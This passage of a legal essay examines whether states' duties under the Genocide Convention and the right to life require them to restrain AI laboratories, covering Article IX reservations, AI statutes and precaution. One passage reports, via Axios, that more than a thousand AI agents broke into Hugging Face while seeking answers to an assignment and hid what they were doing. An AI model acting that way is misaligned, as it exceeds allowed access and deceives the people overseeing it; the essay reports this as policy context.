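The government could not use the founder's philosophy as grounds to close the laboratory or refuse it a licence. That would penalise an opinion, contrary to the Covenant, and in the United States it would very likely violate the First Amendment. American courts allow prosecutors to use a person's words to prove intent, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993). But in *Dawson v. Delaware* (1992), the Court ruled that prosecutors should not have told a sentencing jury that a murderer belonged to a white racist prison gang, because in that case the membership proved only his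 abstract beliefs.

Governments also have a practical reason for restraint. If they closed laboratories whose founders spoke warmly of AI successors, other founders would stop talking about the subject, and governments would lose their easiest source of information about intent. One could reply that nobody has a right to run a frontier laboratory, and that the public should not have to risk its survival on whether a powerful person's enthusiasm for replacement is purely theoretical. That argument justifies closer inspection, but not closing a company that has passed the inspections, at least while founders with more conventional views run equally dangerous systems.

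What the state has to do depends on the facts. If the founder dismissed the safety team, moved the strongest model to a secret site and stopped answering questions, the government would have much better grounds for suspicion. The earlier interviews would then be stronger evidence than they were while the company was cooperating.

### A laboratory that announces a plan to remove humans

In the third version, the company's directors publish a plan to train a system capable of killing everyone, give it control of automated factories and biological laboratories, and let it wipe out humanity within five years. The company has the necessary chips and staff, and former employees confirm that the directors intend to carry out the plan.

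The duty would now require nearly everything the state can lawfully do, and fast. Roughly in this order, the government should:

1. stop the computers that are running or training the system, if necessary by cutting the power
2. take custody of the model and find any copies
3. arrest the people who agreed to the plan
4. warn other states where the company has data centres, suppliers or staff
5. end every contract, subsidy or supply of computing power that helps the company

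The last step matters because a state that kept supplying the company after learning of the plan might be complicit as well as negligent. The fourth matters because someone can copy an AI model's files to another country in hours. If a copy got out despite a competent search, the state would not be in breach, but it would have to keep looking.

A letter asking the company to reconsider would not be enough, though Serbia did less than that. If the government could take control of the company's building and only sent a letter, it would pretty clearly have failed to use the means it had.

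If the company really has the capability, the government should secure the system before finding out whether the announcement was a joke or a publicity stunt. A mistaken seizure delays the company's work by some weeks and perhaps requires the state to pay some compensation, and both can recover from this. But any government could use this argument against a company it disliked for other reasons. A judge should therefore review the seizure within days, and the company should get its property back if the evidence is poor.

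Freedom of expression would not protect the directors, because they would have agreed to commit a crime, not just expressed an opinion. American law punishes conspiracy to commit genocide as severely as the completed crime, but prosecutors might prefer other charges. The federal genocide statute protects the same four kinds of group as the Convention, so a defence lawyer would argue that the directors did not single out any nation or religion. Charges of conspiracy to murder, or of plotting to use a biological weapon, would avoid that argument. The duty to prevent genocide does not require the host state to bring any particular charge, as long as it stops the directors.

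Even to prevent genocide, the state may not torture the directors to find the missing copies or punish an engineer who knew nothing of the plan. If the company has a data centre abroad, the state would have to ask that country's government to shut it down. That government has the same duty and probably has police nearby.

### The laws a state must have ready

Article V of the Convention already requires each party to have the necessary laws, and "in particular" effective penalties, so a government that starts drafting legislation on the day of the announcement is acting too late.

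The Court dealt with this obligation in paragraphs 555 to 574 of the Myanmar judgment. Before the judgment, Verfassungsblog (2026) reported that The Gambia had asked the Court to order Myanmar to suppress incitement and enact a specific criminal law on genocide. According to IIMM, the Court ordered Myanmar to end its ongoing violations by passing laws that give "full effect" to its obligations. IIMM lists no separate order about incitement, as one would expect after the incitement claim failed.

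The word "ongoing" seems to imply that a state without the necessary laws is in breach every day until it passes them, whether or not a genocide is likely. This avoids the argument about when a state breaches the duty to prevent. Even if Pavlopoulos turned out to be wrong about serious risk, a claimant could complain about missing legislation before anyone had died.

It is less clear which laws are necessary. On a narrow reading, Article V covers only criminal penalties. On a broader reading, the words "in particular" show that penalties are just the main example, and a state must also give its officials the powers they need for prevention. A host state with a sound genocide statute but no legal power to enter a laboratory or switch off a system would then be in breach. The broader reading fits the text well, and a treaty that requires prevention would presumably also require the laws to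 carry it out. But no court has applied this reading to a technology, and a government could reply that its ordinary police powers are sufficient. In many countries they would be sufficient for the laboratory with the published plan, but less so for the founder under inquiry, because officials would have no crime to investigate and might depend on the company's cooperation.

By the broader standard, American law has a gap. The federal statute punishes genocide, attempt, conspiracy and incitement, but it gives the government no power to stop a project in advance, as the law on biological weapons does. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a citizen could not use it to make the government act. China may have a more basic problem, because its criminal code has no separate crime of genocide and prosecutors would have to rely on murder and other general offences. If the Court now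 expects specific legislation, China could face the same criticism as Myanmar.

### Whether AI laws turn on a developer's aims

Laws written for AI could fill some of these gaps, and governments have passed or proposed quite a few. Nearly all of them regulate what a system can do, how people use it or what it produces, and hardly any cover the developer's aims.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned practices such as social scoring and reading workers' emotions. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Next Web pointed out that all the bans restrict how people apply AI rather than what a system may be capable of. One ban, on harmful manipulation, does mention aims, but it covers systems that have either the objective or the effect of distorting people's behaviour, so a company can break it without a bad aim.

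Another part of the Act does deal with capability. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses a "systemic risk", and requires the developer to assess and reduce the risks. Under the accompanying code of practice, these include the risk of losing control of the model. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover, and it can ask a company to withdraw a model. These powers are useful over the founder who follows the rules, but would be less useful against the third laboratory. The Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and a company that intends to kill people has no need to put its model on the market. It is also hard to deter developers with fines if they expect the economy to end.

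Congress had passed no general law on the safety of frontier AI by early December 2026, so U.S. states have taken the lead. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but allows 72 hours for reporting. Both laws would help a government learn of a risk, but neither sets up a licensing system or addresses the founder's intentions.

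China regulates generative AI mainly by restricting its output. Rules in force since August 2023 forbid content that promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred or threatens state power, and require some providers to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. They apply to services for the public, so a laboratory that kept its model to itself would fall outside them. Separate rules on research ethics are more relevant because they require an extra review by outside experts for some highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger people's safety or health. These rules list projects by the type of research rather than by who conducts it, though an ethics committee would presumably ask what a project is for.

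The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced in September 2026, would go much further. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and also includes systems capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity". Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a further category, systems with dangerous abilities such as "subverting shutdown commands". The bill would also pause advanced development until a federal regulator has rules in place. It would direct the United States to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Proposes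 AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’* quotes penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the forced end of the company.

The bill would apply whatever the developer's motive. A founder who built a superintelligence to cure cancer could go to prison, while a writer who wanted humans gone could keep writing. This is consistent if one thinks the machine is dangerous whoever builds it, and recent events give that view some support. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the Hugging Face break-in involved more than a thousand OpenAI agents, which were looking for answers to their assignment and tried to hide what they were doing. Nobody at OpenAI had wanted this. However, the bill's definition is very broad, and "a broad range of domains or tasks", read literally, might cover models already on sale.

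If Congress passed and enforced the ban, the United States would probably be doing more than the duty to prevent genocide requires. The duty concerns people a government has reason to suspect, and most developers are not among them.

Anthropic's proposal is much weaker. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. As The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies understandably want this test because it protects them from officials who act on vague fears. But it fits badly with the duty to prevent genocide, which starts when a risk is serious, even if the danger is years away. In the case of the third laboratory, the government would know of the plan now but might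 be unable to block the system until it was nearly ready. It could arrest the directors in the meantime under criminal law. But if it had no other power over the model itself, the limit in its own law would not excuse a failure to act.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | What it turns on | Does the developer's aim matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices | In force | How people use AI | Slightly, in the ban on manipulation |
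| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Computing power and capability | No |
| California's frontier AI law | In force | Computing power and company size | No |
| China's generative AI rules | In force | Content and public availability | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed | Capability | No |
| Anthropic's draft bill | In circulation, under revision | Imminent catastrophic risk | Not in the reported test |
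| US genocide statute | In force | Specific intent and a listed act | Yes |

Lawmakers had good reasons to leave aims out of these laws. People can lie about what they want, and the accidents that most researchers worry about can happen without anyone intending them. A rule about computing power is also much easier to apply than a rule about intent. But the same system is more dangerous when the person who has it hopes to kill with it, and these laws would treat that person like any other chip buyer.

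American law handles this better for dangerous germs. A laboratory that wants to keep anthrax has to register, and the FBI checks each person who will have access. The government can refuse access to anyone its agencies reasonably suspect of terrorism, or of knowing involvement with a group that commits intentional violence. Reasonable suspicion is close to the standard the Court set in 2007 for the duty to prevent genocide. A similar check on the few people who control a frontier model would cover their plans and associates, so a founder who merely admired digital minds should pass.

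Someone who kept a murderous aim secret would probably pass the checks as well. The FBI eventually concluded that a US Army anthrax researcher had mailed the letters that killed five people in 2001. He kept his access to dangerous germs for several years after the checks began.

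## Who could hold a state to the duty?

Suppose a government has good reason to believe that a laboratory on its territory is planning genocide, and does nothing. The people in danger cannot sue the government at the International Court of Justice, because only states can bring cases there, and national courts have mostly declined to enforce the duty. Another state would have to sue, and it would need standing, which is the right to complain about the breach and is now easy to establish. The Court would also need jurisdiction over the state being sued. This is the main obstacle, because neither the United States nor China lets the Court hear such cases against it without its consent.

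### Why The Gambia could sue

The Gambia is in West Africa, far from Myanmar, and did not claim that the Rohingya were its citizens. Myanmar argued that only an injured state could sue, and that the natural claimant was Bangladesh, which had taken in many Rohingya refugees. But Bangladesh could not bring the case because it had made a reservation to Article IX, and Myanmar said this should also stop uninjured states from suing.

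In July 2022 the International Court of Justice rejected this argument by 15 votes to one, with Judge Xue dissenting. It relied on its 1951 advisory opinion, where it had explained that the parties to the Genocide Convention have no separate interests in it, only a common interest in achieving its purposes. Each party therefore owes its obligations to all the others (obligations *erga omnes partes*), and any party may complain of a breach without being injured itself. The Court had applied the same reasoning to the Convention against Torture in 2012, in Belgium's case against Senegal. It also noted that the victims of genocide are often citizens of the state responsible, so if a claimant had to show a special interest, "in many situations no State would be in a position to make a claim".

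This helps a state that wants to act against an AI developer before any harm has occurred, when nobody can show an injury. Any party to the Convention could sue, including one with no AI industry and no citizens in particular danger.

The claimant would still have to show that a dispute existed when it filed the case. The Gambia did this without much effort. Its leaders raised the treatment of the Rohingya in speeches at the UN in 2018 and 2019, and on 11 October 2019 it sent Myanmar a formal diplomatic note accusing it of violating the Convention. Myanmar did not reply, and The Gambia sued a month later. The Court inferred from the silence that Myanmar rejected the accusation, because otherwise a state could avoid lawsuits by staying silent. A government worried about a laboratory abroad could likewise write to the host state, citing the Convention and asking what it was doing about the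 laboratory.

The 2022 judgment established that an uninjured state can ask the Court to find a breach and help end it. In paragraphs 581 to 590 of the 2026 judgment, the Court agreed with The Gambia that such a state can also ask for remedies. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles had let uninjured states claim reparation on the victims' behalf, but the Commission had conceded that this went somewhat beyond existing law, and Myanmar had pointed out that states had hardly ever done it. EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026) calls this the first order of reparation made at the request of an uninjured state.

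Botticelli (2026), in *'Settled by the Court'*, notes that the judges decided to set the amount of compensation themselves, although the Court usually lets the two sides try to agree on it and The Gambia had asked for that. Botticelli's explanation is that The Gambia cannot bargain on behalf of the Rohingya. In a case about an AI developer, how compensation is set would matter only if people had already been harmed. A claimant trying to prevent the harm would mainly want the host state to end its neglect.

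### Which host states have accepted Article IX

The Court can hear a case only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction. A state consents in advance if it joins the Genocide Convention without a reservation to Article IX. About fifteen of the more than 150 parties either reject the article or require their separate consent to each case, according to the Dutch government's copy of the treaty record, overheid.nl's *Convention on the prevention and punishment of the crime of genocide*. Most of the frontier developers are in two of these fifteen or so states.

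| Host state | Some AI developers there | Reservation to Article IX | Can another party sue it under Article IX? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI | 1988: "the specific consent of the United States is required in each case" | Only if it agrees |
| China | Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek | 1983: "does not consider itself bound by article IX" | Only if it agrees |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | 2005: a reservation "with respect to article IX" | Only if it agrees |
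| India | Sarvam AI | 1959: all parties to the dispute must consent | Only if it agrees |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind | None | Yes |
| France | Mistral | None | Yes |
| Canada | Cohere | None (its declaration concerns Palestine) | Yes |
| Israel | AI21 Labs | None (its declaration concerns Palestine) | Yes |
| Switzerland, Saudi Arabia | Research laboratories | None | Yes |

Other states can also use a state's reservation to Article IX against it. If the United States sued the United Kingdom under that article, the British government could rely on the American reservation and refuse to take part. A state that has made a reservation therefore gives up most of its own power to sue, as Bangladesh found.

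Several governments have objected to these reservations. The United Kingdom says it has never been able to accept reservations to Article IX, and Mexico called the American one invalid. The Netherlands went furthest, declaring that it does not consider the United States a party to the Convention. That position would weaken any Dutch accusation that the United States had violated the treaty.

The Court has not taken a case against a state with a reservation to Article IX, even when other states had objected to the reservation. In April 1999 Yugoslavia sued ten NATO countries over the bombing campaign in Kosovo, alleging genocide among other things. The United States and Spain had reservations to Article IX, and the Court dismissed the cases against them within five weeks. The cases against the other eight lasted until 2004, when they failed for other reasons.

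The Democratic Republic of the Congo made a more ambitious argument against Rwanda, that the ban on genocide is so fundamental that no state may exempt itself from being judged on it. In 2006 the Court disagreed, by 15 votes to two. A rule can bind a state even if a court has no power to rule on that state's conduct, and Rwanda's reservation affected only the Court's power. Five judges in the majority nevertheless wrote that the Court should reconsider whether such reservations are compatible with the Convention's purpose.

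The Court applied the rule again in 2025, after Sudan accused the United Arab Emirates of complicity in genocide in Darfur by arming a militia that was killing the Masalit people. The Emirates denied the accusation. Two months after Sudan filed the case, the Court removed it from its list because of the Emirati reservation. Nine judges voted to remove it, and seven would have let it continue for the time being. The rule is therefore less secure than it was, but a claimant would be unwise to rely on it changing.

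The International Court of Justice would almost certainly dismiss a claim against the United States or China under the Genocide Convention, however strong the evidence about the laboratory, because both countries have reservations to the article that gives the court jurisdiction. Either could consent to a particular case, but a government accused of tolerating a genocidal company has little reason to. Rwanda withdrew its reservation in 2008, but neither the United States nor China has shown much interest in doing the same.

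A claimant could sue a different state instead. The host state's reservation does not protect the states that supply the developer, and the duty extends to any state with enough influence. The Netherlands, home to the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, ASML, has made no reservation to Article IX. Neither has South Korea, which makes much of the memory in AI hardware. If a laboratory in California or Shanghai planned to destroy a people and depended on future deliveries, another party could ask the Court whether these two governments had done enough. The claimant would need to show that the Dutch or Korean government could influence the laboratory, which is hard if the laboratory already has its chips. The *Monetary Gold* principle would block the case if the claimant asked the judges to rule on the host state's own conduct.

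The United Kingdom is the easiest of the main host states to hold to the duty. Google DeepMind is in London, Parliament could give British officials the power to inspect it, and Article IX applies to the United Kingdom in full. The British government has also made it harder for itself to dispute the Court's reading of the Convention. It was one of eleven states, along with France and Canada, that intervened in the Myanmar case to argue about what the treaty means. Under the Court's Statute, the interpretation in the judgment is binding on states that intervene in this way. How much that commits them on prevention depends on which articles they addressed and on what the Court decided about serious risk.

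### Orders before a judgment

The Court can act quickly only by ordering provisional measures. A claimant has to show that the rights it asserts are plausible, that they face an urgent risk of irreparable harm, that the measures would protect them, and that the Court appears to have jurisdiction. The jurisdiction requirement again rules out the United States and China. Sudan asked for provisional measures against the Emirates, and the Court refused by 14 votes to two.

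Urgency may be easier to show than it sounds if the state is within the Court's jurisdiction. The Court asks whether the harm could occur at any moment before its final decision, so a danger that might materialise in three years could be urgent if that decision is seven years away. The claimant would still need evidence of a real danger. In its 2020 order on Myanmar, the Court found that the Rohingya remained "extremely vulnerable" (Verfassungsblog, 2026).

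The 2020 order also shows what a host state might have to do. Like Yugoslavia in 1993, Myanmar had to do everything in its power to prevent genocide, including by people under its influence. It also had to preserve evidence and report to the Court after four months, then every six months. For a state with a dangerous laboratory, regular reporting could be the most useful requirement, because officials would have to find out what the laboratory was doing to write the reports. The public might not see them, though. Newlines Institute's *The Case for Making Myanmar's Report Public* noted that Myanmar's first two reports were available only to the Court and The Gambia.

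### The United Nations and countermeasures

Article VIII of the Convention lets any party ask UN bodies to act against genocide. The 2022 judgment confirmed that the party need not have a dispute with anyone. Neither the United States nor China has made a reservation to this article, and the United States invoked it over Darfur in September 2004. The Security Council set up a commission of inquiry, which reported within months that it had found grave crimes but no government policy of genocide. The Council afterwards referred Darfur to the International Criminal Court. An investigation by this route can come much sooner than a judgment in a lawsuit.

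But the Security Council is the only UN body that could order a host state to close a laboratory, and each of its five permanent members can veto such an order. Four of them (the United States, China, the United Kingdom and France) are in the table above, and the fifth is Russia. A veto can also block the enforcement of the Court's judgments. A state that wins at the Court may ask the Council to make the loser comply. Nicaragua tried this in 1986, after the Court ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours, but the United States vetoed the resolution.

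The General Assembly has no veto, and it can ask the Court for an advisory opinion on any legal question. An opinion isn't binding, but it doesn't require any host state's consent, so reservations to Article IX are irrelevant. Governments sometimes object that a request is really an attempt to have the Court settle a dispute without their consent. The Court rejected that objection in its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied West Bank and its 2019 opinion on Britain's control of the Chagos Islands.

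Another advantage of an advisory opinion is that the Assembly chooses the question. It could ask what international law as a whole requires of states whose companies build systems that might kill everyone, so the judges would not first have to decide whether human extinction is genocide. The Assembly would need to word the question carefully, because vague questions tend to get vague answers. In 1996 the Court advised that using nuclear weapons would generally be illegal, but it could not say whether that held when a state's survival was at stake.

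No UN body appears to have asked the Court for an opinion on AI. In August 2025 the Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular international dialogue about governing it, but neither can rule on what the law requires. The climate opinion is the obvious model. Law students in the Pacific began campaigning for it in 2019, Vanuatu took up the idea, the Assembly made the request in March 2023, and the Court answered in July 2025. The whole process took six years, which is a long time in AI, but the Court needed only 28 months. A request from a more specialised body could fail. When the World Health Organization asked about nuclear weapons, the Court refused to answer because their legality was outside that agency's work.

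States can also put pressure on a host state directly. They can take unfriendly but lawful steps at any time, such as recalling an ambassador or refusing to buy a company's products. A countermeasure is an act that would normally break international law, such as suspending a trade agreement, but is lawful because it responds to another state's breach. It must be proportionate and not involve force, and the state taking it must normally call on the other to comply first.

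Countermeasures require an actual breach, and it is uncertain whether a state breaches the duty before any genocide happens. The 2001 articles clearly allow injured states to take countermeasures, but leave open what other states may do. One could argue that a state which tolerates a threat to all humans injures every other state. That seems sensible, but no court has considered it. The practical problem is probably worse than these legal ones, because few countries could put much economic pressure on the United States or China without hurting themselves more.

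### What The Gambia won

Human Rights Watch's *International Court of Justice Judgment in Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) notes that Myanmar cannot appeal the judgment. According to IIMM's summary, the court ordered Myanmar to pass the laws the Convention requires, investigate everyone reasonably suspected and prosecute where warranted, and guarantee that it will not repeat its violations. Myanmar must also allow displaced Rohingya to return safely and reunite their families. It must pay compensation, which Serbia did not have to do in 2007, and report within two years on what it has done and how much it should pay.

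The Court has usually presumed that a state will obey the law once the Court has ruled on what it is, so it has seldom ordered guarantees of non-repetition. As EJIL: Talk! explains, the judges did not presume this of Myanmar, because it continued to exclude the Rohingya and persistently denied that anyone had harmed them. The judges considered the nature of the obligation, the gravity of the breach and the risk of repetition. If the Court applied the same test to a host state that had ignored repeated warnings about a laboratory, it would quite likely order guarantees, which might include regular inspections.

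The Court also declined to order Myanmar to grant citizenship to all Rohingya, as The Gambia had asked, because the majority thought this went beyond what was appropriate. Judges Brant and Pillay criticised the refusal. The Court might similarly hesitate to tell a government exactly how to license AI, and would probably let it choose the means of meeting its duty.

It is uncertain whether the Rohingya will get anything. Moffett (2026), in *Repairing a Genocide*, praises the order but warns that turning legal recognition into real redress is "another matter entirely". The day after the judgment, Myanmar's government called it unfair. Its spokeswoman pointed out that the judges had split nine to six, according to AsiaOne's *Myanmar dismisses UN court ruling finding country responsible of Rohingya genocide* (2026). She speaks for President Min Aung Hlaing, who would have to carry out the judgment.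 He commanded the army in 2017, so an honest investigation would have to examine him.

Myanmar's record under the 2020 order is mixed. *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* (Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, 2026) records that all the judges supported the order, including the one Myanmar had chosen. In April 2020 the president's office instructed officials and soldiers not to commit genocide or destroy evidence. Myanmar then submitted its first five reports on schedule, even though the army overthrew the elected government in February 2021. But the Court eventually found that Myanmar had failed to protect the evidence. The Gambia had also alleged violations of the two orders on preventing genocide. Verfassungsblog reports that it wanted restitution and compensation for all the violations it alleged. IIMM lists only the violation concerning evidence.

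A government can therefore file its reports on time while evidence disappears. This would be a serious weakness in an AI case, because a company can delete a model's records in minutes and the Court has no inspectors.

### Does the duty matter without a court?

Many international lawyers would say that all this puts too much weight on lawsuits. Governments employ legal advisers to tell them what the law requires, and ministers usually prefer not to break it even when nobody can sue them. In the Congo's case against Rwanda, the Court stressed that states must obey the Convention whether or not they accept its jurisdiction. On this view, an American official who learns of a genocidal plan at a laboratory has the same duty as a British one, despite the US reservation to Article IX.

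There is good evidence that the duty affects what governments do. British officials reviewed the risk of genocide in Gaza for months, and Dutch officials warned that their state could be liable for inaction. Both did so without an order from the International Court of Justice against their own government. But the best-known example is discouraging. On 1 May 1994, a few weeks into the genocide in Rwanda, a Pentagon discussion paper advised caution about using the word "genocide", because a finding of genocide might commit the United States to "do something". American officials spent much of the next few weeks avoiding the word so that they would not trigger the duty.

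Governments could avoid the word "genocide" more easily with AI than they did in Rwanda, where the facts made it almost impossible to avoid for long. In most cases of human replacement, government lawyers would have a respectable argument that the word does not apply, and a government that regarded its leading AI company as a strategic asset would welcome that argument. The duty is likely to influence officials most when the facts are plain, for example if a company announced that it would destroy a particular people, but a decent government would stop that company under its own criminal law anyway. An authoritative interpretation would make more difference in doubtful cases, and the United States and China cannot veto a request for one in the General Assembly.

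## Do other international duties reach AI developers more easily?

A government can answer a claim under the Genocide Convention by denying that human replacement is genocide, but this defence does not affect its other duties. States must protect the right to life, and they must not let people use their territory to cause serious harm in other countries. They are also negotiating a treaty that would oblige them to prevent crimes against humanity. None of these duties requires that the victims belong to a protected group or that anyone intend to destroy one. The first two also apply to unintended harm, so they might cover the accident that many AI safety researchers fear most.

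### An argument from the right to life

Lawyers have written little about this. Sancin (2024), in *Agora*, introduced a set of articles on AI and the right to life by noting a lack of in-depth research on how the two interact, and most of the articles concern weapons, humanitarian aid or space. The main argument about extinction is by Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. These three law professors in Hong Kong conclude that states already have a duty to regulate AI because it might kill everyone. They reason roughly as follows:

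1. Many experts think that AI could cause human extinction, although scientists disagree about whether the danger is real.
2. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm.
3. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and covers threats to human life as well as to the environment.
4. It requires states to act, and does not merely permit them to.
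5. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to their lives, including uncertain threats.
6. States must do this whether the threat comes from officials, private companies or no human at all.
7. States must therefore regulate the development of AI, whoever builds it.

Human rights treaties bind only states, so a company cannot violate the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The United Nations has principles on how businesses should respect human rights, but companies have no legal duty to follow them. Druzin and colleagues therefore rely on the state's "positive obligation" to protect people, which goes beyond its duty not to kill them. In 2019 the Human Rights Committee, the body of independent experts that monitors the Covenant, found that Paraguay had breached this obligation. Private soybean farms had sprayed pesticides that poisoned their neighbours,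 one of whom died, and the state had not enforced its own rules.

The duty to protect life also applies when no human causes the threat. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the right to life by failing to protect a town from mudslides. A state can therefore hardly excuse a failure to protect people from a dangerous AI system by saying that the system has no intentions.

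Under this argument, a host state has the same basic duty whether a founder dreads human extinction or would welcome it. The founder's statements would still matter as evidence.

### Is precaution binding law?

The claim that precaution is a general obligation is the hardest part of the argument to defend. The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which is about the environment and is not binding. States have since put similar wording into treaties on climate, fisheries, chemicals and genetically modified organisms. A World Trade Organization agreement also lets governments provisionally restrict food imports while the science is incomplete. Druzin and colleagues infer that the principle now extends beyond the environment to dangerous technology.

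International judges have been more hesitant, as the article's footnotes show. In a 1998 dispute about hormones in beef, the WTO's appeal judges thought the precautionary principle still awaited "authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law. A WTO panel on genetically modified crops found in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised it as part of general or customary law. Judges of the law of the sea tribunal saw "a trend" towards such recognition in 2011. In its climate opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice treated precaution as a guide to interpreting and applying other rules.

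Judges do enforce the precautionary principle in fields where a treaty or an established right gives them a legal basis. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights invoked it against Romania, which had not properly assessed the dangers of a gold mine that used cyanide. In a 2016 case about electronic cigarettes, the European Union's top court held that lawmakers had to act once they knew of serious scientific information about possible risks.

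Lawyers also disagree about whether the principle obliges states to do anything. James Crawford, a judge of the International Court of Justice, wrote that it can mean only that regulation is justified before the evidence is clear. On that reading, a state could cite the principle to defend restrictions on AI against complaints from trading partners, but would not breach it by doing nothing.

The most demanding version of the precautionary principle would reverse the burden of proof, so a company could not release a system until it had shown the system was safe. Druzin and colleagues think this makes sense for AI because developers know the most about their own products, but they accept that it lacks enough international support. In 2010, the Court declined to reverse the burden on precautionary grounds in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river. For frontier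 models, reversing the burden might amount to a ban, because nobody knows how to prove that such a system is safe.

Critics object that precaution ignores the harm caution can cause. The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that the benefits of AI are certain while the danger of extinction is disputed, so regulators should wait until they know more. This argument has some force, because delays in finding new medicines also kill people, and the right to life protects those patients too. But waiting for proof is a poor policy when the proof might be the disaster itself. Even Cass Sunstein, whose criticism of the precautionary principle McGinnis relies on, accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Sunstein would have regulators choose the cheapest measures that work. His position answers McGinnis's general point, but it doesn't settle how much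 a government should slow AI down.

The argument may not depend on precaution being a general obligation. If the right to life already covers threats that are foreseeable but unproven, judges would only need to use precaution to interpret that right, which is close to the role the Court gave it in 2025.

### How foreseeable must the threat be?

The Human Rights Committee's General Comment 36, on the right to life, does not bind states but carries a good deal of weight. The Committee expects states to exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and considers that a state can violate the right even if nobody dies. A claimant relying on this right would therefore avoid the argument about whether a state can breach the duty to prevent genocide before any genocide happens. Yuval Shany, the comment's lead author, said that states have to address the causes of a violation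 because they cannot intervene at the last minute.

The Committee endorses precaution only in the comment's passage on the environment and climate change. But it also tells states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of private hands, so it evidently thinks the right to life covers dangers to whole populations.

The Committee has been more cautious than Druzin and colleagues suggest. They cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), a complaint about climate change by Indigenous people from the Torres Strait Islands, because the Committee considered the threat of sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. However, the islanders lost on the right to life because most of the Committee thought that Australia still had time to protect them. The Committee found violations only of other rights. A host state could similarly say that it still had time to deal with AI, though that answer would get weaker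 as the forecasts got shorter.

The *Osman* test of a "real and immediate risk" applies to claims that the police should have protected a particular person. For dangerous industries, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether the state had adequate rules and enforced them. In April 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and buried nearby slum houses, killing 39 people. Experts had warned of such an explosion almost two years earlier, but nobody had installed a system to vent the gas. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court held that Turkey had violated the right to life. It said that rules for dangerous activities must cover licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision.

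This list is more specific than anything the International Court of Justice has said about preventing genocide, and a lawyer could apply it to an AI laboratory. A government with no licensing system and no inspectors would struggle to defend itself. One with weak rules would have a better defence, because the European Court lets states choose their methods and does not demand impossible or disproportionate efforts.

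But anyone who read the experts' report knew there was methane in the tip. In *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025), the European Court went somewhat further and accepted uncertainty about how much damage a proven danger was doing. Criminals had spent decades dumping and burning toxic waste around Naples, and the Court found that Italy had violated the right to life although residents could not prove that the waste had caused their own illnesses. Druzin and colleagues put extinction by AI in another category, in which scientists disagree about whether the danger exists at all. No court appears to have held that a state must protect life against such a danger.

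Duties to prevent smaller disasters may reach AI developers more easily, because such disasters are much easier to foresee than human extinction. For example, someone might use AI to help make a biological weapon, or an AI agent might damage a hospital's computers. A state that licensed and inspected AI laboratories to prevent a thousand deaths would need many of the same powers as one trying to prevent eight billion, so a claimant might do better to focus on smaller disasters and say little about extinction.

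### Who counts as a victim?

Individuals can complain to the Human Rights Committee or the European Court only as victims, not on behalf of humanity. They must show that the state's conduct affects them personally, which is difficult when a danger threatens everyone. In 1990, 6,588 people complained to the Committee that the Netherlands had endangered their lives by agreeing to host American cruise missiles with nuclear warheads. The Committee rejected the complaint in 1993 because the preparations had not placed them under an imminent threat. In *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* (1997), people who lived near a nuclear power station wanted a court to review its licence. They lost because they had not shown that the station exposed them to a specific and imminent danger.

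Climate cases have loosened the requirement, but only for some claimants. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older women argued that Switzerland was doing too little about the warming that made heatwaves deadlier. The European Court held that four individual members were not victims, since climate change had not affected them intensely enough, but it let the association sue. Switzerland lost, partly because it had not worked out how much carbon it could still emit. The judges based their decision against Switzerland on the right to private and family life and did not rule on the right to life. They also tied the exception for associations to the special features of climate change, so a group campaigning about AI might not be allowed to sue on the same basis.

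On the same day, the European Court rejected a claim by six young people in Portugal against their own country and 32 others. The court found that the other states' emissions did not bring the six under those states' jurisdiction, and that they had not tried the Portuguese courts first. By that reasoning, people in Lisbon could not use the European Convention against the British government over a laboratory in London.

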